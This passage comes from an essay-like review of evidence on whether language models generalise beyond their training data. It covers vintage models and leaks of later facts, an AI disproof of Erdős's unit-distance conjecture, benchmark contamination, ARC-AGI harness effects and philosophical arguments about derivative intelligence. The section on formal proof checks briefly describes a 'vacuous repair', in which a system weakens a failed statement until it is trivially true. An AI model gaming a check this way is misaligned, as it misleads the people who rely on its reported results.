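Modern wording explains some of this weakness. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions about activities that have hardly changed, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote them in the style of an earlier period, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.0% for GPT-1900 and from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM, hardly changed for talkie, and fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B. Each kind of model did better in the language of its training text. This fits the evidence from altered tasks that familiarity affects performance even when the underlying problem is similar.

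### Leaks of later facts

A vintage model is useful only if its training text ends at the cut-off, and so far none of the larger ones has fully met this condition. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents with signs of a later date, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights still clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The version with 13 billion weights also contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated modern documents can cause such leaks, as can old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

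Post-training can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues used material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to converse, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, the smaller version wrote in the style of an online list. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only replies made up of words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

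They also tested several vintage models for leaks, using 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They asked each model what it knew about an event and what year it happened. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information beyond the question's wording. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Events before the cut-off, strict | Events before the cut-off, relaxed | Events after the cut-off, strict | Events after the cut-off, relaxed |
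|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. TypewriterLM could date and describe only 6.2% of the events that its training text should have covered, so the test would probably miss most leaked events too. talkie recalls more, and its 0.9% for later events is about nine out of 1,025.

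Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a fault in library records. The recorded date for a volume of a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for 1913 if the series had begun by then.

Misdated journal volumes are a particularly serious problem for the Einstein test, because physicists publish new theories in long-running journals. A few such volumes could contain general relativity itself, or later discussions of it. Anyone claiming that a vintage model had rediscovered the theory would need to search the training text for leaks of that specific idea, because a low average leakage rate across historical events is weak evidence that one particular theory did not leak.

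### What a small model's failure can show

If talkie could not derive general relativity, the cause might be the age of its text, the quality of the scans or the size of the model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 1,800 times as much as talkie.

Testing the modern twin could help separate these causes. Its web text probably includes explanations of general relativity. If it can't work through a derivation from its training data, then talkie's failure to invent the theory would show only that models of this size are bad at advanced physics. The failure would be informative if a modern model of the same size could do equally hard reasoning on familiar material and the vintage model, given the same background in its prompt, could not.

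Even a large model's failure would be weak evidence that it lacks originality, because thousands of physicists in 1911 had access to the same literature and hardly any of them would have passed the test. Easier discoveries would make a more useful scale, since researchers could see which ones a model reached instead of getting a single pass or fail. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions that came soon after talkie's cut-off, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. They also mention Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

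They have also tried a measure that doesn't require an invention, recording how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose after the cut-off, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Larger models might show whether surprise at later events falls as models improve, which would be a sign of better prediction. But descriptions of later decades also contain new names and vocabulary, so greater surprise does not necessarily mean that a model failed to predict the events.

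talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of when they released it. They planned to follow it in the summer of 2026 with one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They also estimated that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. Historical text is finite, however, so vintage models may never have as much training data as the largest modern ones.

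### The unit-distance conjecture

Unsolved mathematical problems let researchers test the strongest modern models without removing anything from their training data. They also avoid a difficulty with physics. As Science 2.0 points out, a valid proof settles a question within mathematics, whereas a consistent physical theory can still be wrong about the universe.

One such problem is to place points on a flat sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. Three points in an equilateral triangle give three such pairs, and seven points arranged as a hexagon with one in the middle give 12. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how quickly the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of points, n, increases.

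A square grid has surprisingly many pairs of points one centimetre apart. A grid of 100 by 100 points with one-centimetre spacing has 19,800 such pairs, or about two per point. Shrinking the grid until a longer step between points is one centimetre long can produce more. A step of a columns and b rows is √(a² + b²) grid spacings long. The best lengths are those whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways, because each way gives more directions in which a point can have another point one centimetre away.

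| Square of the chosen length | Ways to write it as a sum of two squares | Pairs at that length | Pairs per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 19,800 | 2.0 |
| 65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 72,144 | 7.2 |
| 1,105 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 98,176 | 9.8 |

With larger grids and better-chosen lengths, the number of pairs per point grows without limit. But it grows extremely slowly, and is eventually overtaken by any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. In exact terms:

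for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, the number of pairs is at most n^(1+ε)

Mathematicians had proved only a much weaker limit, that the number of pairs grows no faster than a constant multiple of n^(4/3).

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in which the number of pairs exceeds n^(1+ε). The proof had to cover an infinite family of arrangements because, for each ε, the conjecture allows exceptions up to some size.

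The improvement may also be invisible at any size that a person could draw. If, for illustration, the number of pairs per point grew exactly as n^0.01, it would be only 1.3 for a trillion points, far fewer than in an ordinary grid, but ten billion for 10^1000 points. A computer search that counted pairs in trial arrangements would therefore have been unlikely to reveal the pattern.

### Familiar tools and original ideas

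The problem had been well known for 80 years, so the model's training text is unlikely to have contained a disproof that everyone had overlooked. But it would have contained the problem, earlier attempts to solve it and a large body of mathematics that might help.

One assessment of the disproof is that the model invented no new mathematical tools, and another is that its ideas were original. These can both be right, because the first is about the methods in the proof and the second is about how they were chosen and combined. Human mathematicians also solve famous problems with tools that others developed, so the absence of new tools would not by itself distinguish the model's work from theirs. Whether such a combination is original depends on which account of creativity one accepts, which a later section covers.

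The distinction between using tools and making them still matters when judging models' progress. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list AI examples of the first two, including weather prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new frameworks, they list human examples but only a question mark for AI. They add that the categories overlap. For instance, the description of a black hole was technically just one solution to the equations of general relativity, which were a new framework, yet it changed how physicists understood the theory.

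The disproof is stronger evidence against the confinement premise than talkie's one-line programs. If the model produced the proof without a person supplying the central idea, it solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve using the same literature. Being confined to the training distribution is hardly a limitation if that distribution includes solutions to problems that no one who wrote the training text could solve. A defender of the premise would have to accept such a broad distribution to argue that the proof lies within it because a source that produces mathematical papers has some probability of producing this one.

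Another AI system later rediscovered the disproof without internet access. Repeating a result can show that it did not depend on one company's model. But the second model's weights could already have contained the proof, so the rediscovery is independent evidence only if the model's knowledge cut-off came before May 2026 and nobody added the result in later training. Even then, the prompt could still have contained a hint. Most people expected the conjecture to be true, so telling a system to look for a disproof gives away part of the answer.

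### Successes without a count of failures

Other unsolved problems that Erdős posed have become tests of AI systems. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine of them, including two that had been open for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

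A proof that passes such a check is almost certainly valid, but the check applies only to the statement as written in the formal language. A system that can't prove a conjecture might prove a weaker one that looks similar. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* discusses an extreme version, the "vacuous repair", in which a system weakens a failed statement until it is trivially true while keeping the original objects and notation. For example, a theorem about every arrangement of points with some property is trivially true if no arrangement has that property. So someone who understands the original problem still has to compare it with the formal statement.

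A system that finds nine solutions in nine attempts is far more reliable than one that needs thousands, so a count of solutions is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, avoids this problem in FrontierMath Erdős by fixing both the list of problems and the budget for attempting them. By September 2026, 2 of its 68 problems had been solved under that budget, a rate of 2.9%. The rate is uncertain because there were so few successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

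A low success rate can still produce a long list of achievements. At 2.9%, a developer that attempted 700 similar problems would expect about 20 solutions, and could announce all 20 without mentioning the other 680. Readers could not tell this developer's system from one that had solved 20 problems out of 20. One valid solution to an unsolved problem is enough to refute the claim that models can never go beyond known results, but judging how often a model will do so requires counting the failures as well.

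In October 2026, OpenAI published the largest such list, 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts cannot all be counted as confirmed discoveries. Mathematicians must also judge which correct results are new and which of those matter, because a proof checker cannot determine either.

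It can also be hard to tell how much of a result came from the model. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that he used about 400 million tokens and that OpenAI provided the computing power. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Whatever the theory's merits, readers can't tell from a finished paper which ideas the physicist proposed, which came from the model, or how many of the model's suggestions he discarded.

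The same uncertainty affects results that developers attribute to a model alone, if they don't disclose the prompts, the training data and the computing power. The training data might include an unpublished partial solution, and the developers might have used enough computing power for thousands of failed attempts per success. The prompt matters most for originality, because a mathematician who suggests the right kind of construction may already have supplied the hardest step, even if the model writes the whole proof.

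## What a test result can show about generalisation

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, but most unsolved problems are too hard to be useful for comparing models. Most evidence about language models therefore consists of scores on fixed tests. A score measures how often a model satisfied one marking rule on one set of tasks, with one technical set-up. A claim about generalisation covers tasks outside that set, and a score can overstate or understate how well the model would do on them.

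### Contamination

If test questions or their answers are in the training data, a model can score well by recalling them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found both the wording and the answer online for 13.8%. Suppose a model scores 74% on a test with that much contamination and recalls every contaminated answer. It still answered about 70% of the other questions correctly, so contamination raised its score by only about 4 points.

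The amount of contamination is hard to measure. The same audit hid a word or a wrong answer option in each question and had six models restore it. This test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, but a model can often predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence without having memorised the question, and the audit had no newly written questions for comparison. The audit also reworded 100 questions to describe their subjects indirectly, and accuracy fell by 7 points on average. The change ranged from a slight rise for GPT-4o to a fall of almost 15 points for two other models. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

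Writing new questions avoids most of these difficulties. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K problems, a sign of memorisation. The scores of the strongest models of the time barely dropped, and even the worst affected models solved many of the new problems. Because GSM1k resembles GSM8K by design, it tests only for copied answers.

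Faulty marking can make a score too low. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4%) rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as low as 83.6%. A model that had memorised the original solutions could score higher by reproducing details that the tests required.

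Researchers can also compare a model's results on material from before and after its knowledge cut-off. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) gave models the research questions from 30 neuroscience papers. For each paper, the model proposed topics and studies, read the results and drew conclusions. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cut-offs. Cui takes this as evidence that models rely on interpolation within familiar science, but accepts that missing facts or contamination could also explain it.

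The game accepts a proposal only if its wording is close enough to what the paper's researchers did, so a sensible proposal for a different study counts as a failure. This gives an unusual advantage to a model that remembers the paper, and the fall in performance after the cut-off may show only that the model has lost this advantage. Later papers may also build on recent findings that the model has never read about, and a scientist who had missed a year of journals would have the same difficulty.

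The later papers could simply be harder, but we can test this by comparing models with different training cut-offs. A paper from autumn 2024 could be in the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cut-off was January 2025, but not in that of OpenAI's o3, whose cut-off was June 2024. Both models would do worse on such papers if they were harder, but only o3 would if the higher scores on earlier papers came from memory.

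### Whether one test can stand for others

Even an uncontaminated test usually covers only one kind of shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test predicts success on another. They fine-tuned open models to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. The table shows some results for two models of similar size, each fine-tuned on 128 examples from the SNLI collection. Guessing would score 50%.

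| Collection | Kind of sentence | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | Descriptions of photographs | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Many kinds of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | School science | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | Pairs in which shared words are misleading | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | Pairs with nearly the same words, often in a different order | 49.7% | 69.6% |

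A researcher who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises better than OLMo2, and one who used only PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Models that do better on their training source also tend to do better elsewhere, so scores on two OOD tests can rise together for that reason alone. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many points during fine-tuning and calculated:

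residual = actual OOD score − OOD score predicted from the score on the training source

If a model is predicted to score 60% on HANS and scores 65%, its residual is +5 points. If residuals on HANS and PAWS rise and fall together, progress on one is a sign of progress on the other, beyond what the training source would predict. The researchers found no general pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size.

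The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion weights, so results may be more consistent on other tasks. But a single out-of-distribution score supports a claim only about the shift it tests, and extending that claim to other shifts requires evidence that scores on the different shifts are correlated.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A low score can come from an obstacle that has little to do with the ability under test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers attributed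 this to a limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had to list every move, and the longest lists exceeded their output limits. He also showed that some versions of a second puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. When he instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they did very well.

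Lawsen's objection is right about the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the models could write only about 64,000. But ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. Accumulated mistakes could explain at least some of these failures, since a model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 without error only 36% of the time. The models' success at writing a program to solve the puzzle is also ambiguous, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they may have remembered the code.

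### ARC-AGI and Chollet's definition of intelligence

The software engineer François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure generalisation directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it by adding training data or by building in their own knowledge of the task. In simplified form, his definition is:

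intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it learns from. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from that experience. If one player needs ten games to reach a given standard and another needs ten million, they have the same skill, but the first learned far more efficiently.

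Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar priors. An early version of o3 scored 87.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for Anthropic's model.

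A model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how her group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simpler puzzles of the same kind and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A solver may state a different rule from the one it used, but some of the correct grids probably came from rules that would fail on other puzzles.

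Mitchell recommends this kind of control for testing any unfamiliar mind. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level:

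level score = (actions the human baseline needed ÷ actions the model needed)², up to a maximum of 1

The baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and a model needed 100, the model would score 1%, so a model can get a low score even if it finishes the game. When the test came out, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1%.

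### How a harness changes the score

To play the games, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what information it keeps between them. People can build their own solutions into a harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness written by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness containing as much human knowledge as possible at 95.3% on the public games, and an adapted general-purpose harness at 5.2%. The people who wrote strategies into the harness deserve much of the credit for a score like 95.3%.

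A harness can also limit a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% overall with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. A tripling to 38.3% would imply a starting score of about 13%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that it was fair to use general-purpose settings available to every user, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark.

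### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on non-public games from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI offers to all its customers. The table shows Astra's scores at four of the six levels of reasoning effort tested.

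| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8% because both models used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

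The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, with its memory features, can work out and win almost every game in the test. It also makes 62.7% a poor estimate of how many of these games Astra can understand. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, so much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% probably comes from how well it can keep track of what it has already learned.

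With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. More importantly, counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game, while Chollet's definition also includes what the player already knows. ARC Prize tries to keep this prior knowledge equal by using only basic concepts, but this works less well if developers train models on similar games.

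The Decoder points out in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, but improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

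OpenAI also released Astra after the format was public, so Astra's scores are strong evidence that it can master new games of a known type, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar types of task. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real problems. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and does not claim that Astra has it.

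### Claims that no result could refute

The claim that models are confined to their training distribution is circular if the only evidence that a task was in-distribution is that a model solved it. Someone who holds this view can respond to Astra's success by saying that the games must have been in-distribution, which will always be true if the training source is described broadly enough.

The reply can be tested when it has support other than the score. For example, if a developer trained a model on similar games, the model should do worse on games with unfamiliar combinations of rules, and Witness provides some evidence of that. shash42 argues that developers can now raise a score without the test questions, because they can create suitable training data from a description of the kind of task. If so, keeping the questions secret offers limited protection, and a good test also has to change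 in ways that developers can't predict.

Someone who believes that models generalise well can make the opposite mistake and blame every failure on the prompt, the output limit or the harness. Such explanations are sometimes right, as they were for some of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 was testable because it concerned a specific obstacle, which OpenAI removed before measuring the score again. If the score had stayed low, the failure would have needed another explanation. A defender who proposes a new obstacle each time one is removed, or promises that the next model will succeed, is no longer making a claim about the model that failed.

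### Comparing models with people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but even more so.

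The comparison combines how much practice a learner needs with how well the skill carries over to other work. Models clearly need far more text than people. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Whether skills carry over less well in models depends more on the task. Less than a year after Sutskever's interview, Astra needed fewer actions than most people on ARC-AGI-3, although its training may have included similar games.

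People are also poor at predicting where a model will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants learned how a model had done on one question, then judged whether it would answer another correctly, and were often wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could produce worse results, because people who had seen them succeed relied on them for questions they got wrong.

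We usually expect a person who can solve a difficult physics problem to manage simple arithmetic, but that inference is less reliable for a model. A foolish mistake or an impressive answer in a chat is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

### The parts of a testable claim

The claim "Language models can't generalise like people" is too vague to test. The table lists what a testable version must specify, with an invented example of each part.

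| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model could have learned from | Researchers have searched all of it, and removed every game that combines reversed controls with moving walls |
| Shift | How the new tasks differ | Games with both rules, after training on games with one or the other |
| Measure | What counts as success | Share of levels completed within 200 actions |
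| Baseline | What to compare the result with | The same model on games with one rule, and adults on both kinds of game |
| Range | Which tasks and models the claim covers | Turn-based games on a small grid, for this model |

The claim then becomes that when this model moves from games with one of the two rules to games with both, the share of levels it completes will fall by at least 20 percentage points more than the share adults complete. Suppose the model falls from 90% to 60% while adults fall from 85% to 75%. The model has lost 30 points and the adults 10, so the result supports the claim. If the model had fallen only to 80%, it would have lost 10 points, the same as the adults, and the claim would be false.

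The games with one rule separate the effect of the new combination from general skill at games. The researchers would also have to ask the adults which games they had played before, since nobody can search a person's memory. They would also need to check that games with both rules are not much harder for a model that has trained on them. A result for reversed controls and moving walls might not hold for other pairs of rules, so a broader claim would need tests on many pairs. For most commercial models, only the developer could run even the first of these tests.

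## Whether intelligence learned from human text is derivative

Tests of generalisation measure what a model can do, but the originality premise concerns whether an ability learned from human writing belongs to the model or to the people who wrote it.

A similar question arose before electronic computers existed. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

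Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from seeds that teachers had planted. Later he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

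Language models are closer to Turing's educated machine than to Lovelace's engine. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they don't write rules for translating a poem or finding a fault in a program, and they could not write most such rules. Anyone applying Lovelace's objection to a language model therefore has to trace its abilities to the people who wrote the training text, not to its programmers.

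### Three senses of "derivative"

People who call a model's intelligence derivative may be making any of these claims:

- **Causal:** the model's ability came from human writing.
- **Semantic:** the model's outputs have meaning only because authors and users supply it.
- **Attributive:** the credit for the ability belongs to human culture, not to the model.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A student who learns algebra from a textbook owes the ability to someone else's writing, but she means what she writes and deserves credit for solving a new problem. A calculator did not learn from anyone's sums, yet its numerals stand for numbers only because people use them that way.

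### Learning from other people

The causal argument has two premises:

1. A language model got its abilities from human writing.
2. An ability that a learner got from other people's work is derivative.

The first premise is mostly true. Reinforcement learning adds something no person wrote, since the model learns from its own checked attempts, but by then the model has already learned from human text.

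The usual objection to the second premise, the parity reply, is that people also learn from others. Hardly anyone works out language, arithmetic or chemistry alone. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro lists, as one warning sign of unfair scepticism, the view that training data disqualifies a machine when education does not disqualify a person. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, Underwood cites the linguist Christopher Manning's view that people are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos but have so much more power because of language. If the second premise were true, nearly all human ability would be derivative too, and the word would no longer distinguish people from models.

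Learners can also go beyond what they saw others do. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. They learned the task by watching, but when tested alone they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move.

The parity reply shows that learning from human text cannot alone settle whether a model's intelligence is derivative, but it does not show that models learn as people do. Critics point out that people act on the world, learn from far less data, and made the culture that models learn from.

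### Acting on the world

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human thinking develops through bodily contact with the environment and through shared practices, whereas text-based models learn from the traces these practices leave in language. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, draw a similar contrast in their theory of culture between imitation, which passes existing knowledge from one person to another, and innovation, which gets new knowledge from a changing world. They regard language models as very efficient imitators.

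They tested this with problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee but doesn't help, while the pot can hold the hot cup. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. Five language models were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one.

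In a second set of experiments, children explored a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to do the same. The comparison shows how well each learner drew conclusions from the data, but not how well each could experiment, because only the children chose what to try.

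These results are from 2023 models, and the paper's subtitle refers to what children can do that models cannot "(yet)". Later systems can learn by acting, at least in simple artificial worlds, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Contact with the world matters partly because it lets a learner correct mistakes that all its sources share. A system that only passes on knowledge will repeat them. But people also rely on sources, and most people who know that copper conducts electricity have never measured it. Mathematics also allows corrections without physical experiments, as the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture showed.

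### Learning from less, and making the culture

Models need far more text than people do, but in a 2026 *Nature* article, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reply that slow learning does not make the resulting ability less real. A chess master who needed ten years is as good a player as one who needed one year, as a commenter quotes them under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

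The commenter, Elisa Freschi, objects that such a large difference suggests that babies and models learn differently, with babies recognising a pattern and models relying on sheer quantity. Her suspicion is reasonable because a learner that has read more is more likely to have met something close to any given question. But it concerns how the model answers, which researchers can test with altered tasks and unsolved problems. The number of examples alone cannot show that the ability belongs to the people who supplied them.

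The remaining difference is historical. People produced language, mathematics and science without a library of earlier human writing to learn from, and no language model has done anything similar. Groups of people can still do this, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed a new sign language from the late 1970s, after schools brought them together.

But this compares one model with many generations of people. No individual made human culture, and most people add little to it. The historian Jacques Barzun observed in *The House of Intellect* (1959) that millions of people learn the alphabet though they could never have invented it. We don't conclude that their reading is someone else's achievement. The fact that people came first shows that models depend on them for their existence and starting knowledge, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit for a particular result.

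### Whether the meaning is borrowed

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A map is about a town, and a belief can be about the weather. John Searle argued that a map's intentionality is derived, because it depends on people who use the map, while a belief has its own. John Haugeland called this second kind "original intentionality".

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. The man's answers are good, but he doesn't understand them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

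Daniel Dennett rejected the idea that human intentionality is original. He imagined someone who wants to survive in hibernation for centuries and builds a robot to protect their body. The robot makes its own decisions, but its purposes derive from its owner's. Dennett argued that our purposes are derived in the same way, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. If he is right, a purpose can be real even though it is derived.

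*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's simple training objective with evolution's objectives, such as staying alive and reproducing. A simple objective can produce complicated abilities, so training a model to predict tokens does not mean that it learned little.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than the claim that a model's meaning is borrowed. They argue that:

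1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. Their outputs therefore have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant.

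The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her implicit intention consists in which concept caused her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything comparable. A model learns in training which tokens occur together, and at the input, it represents "bat" with the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment.

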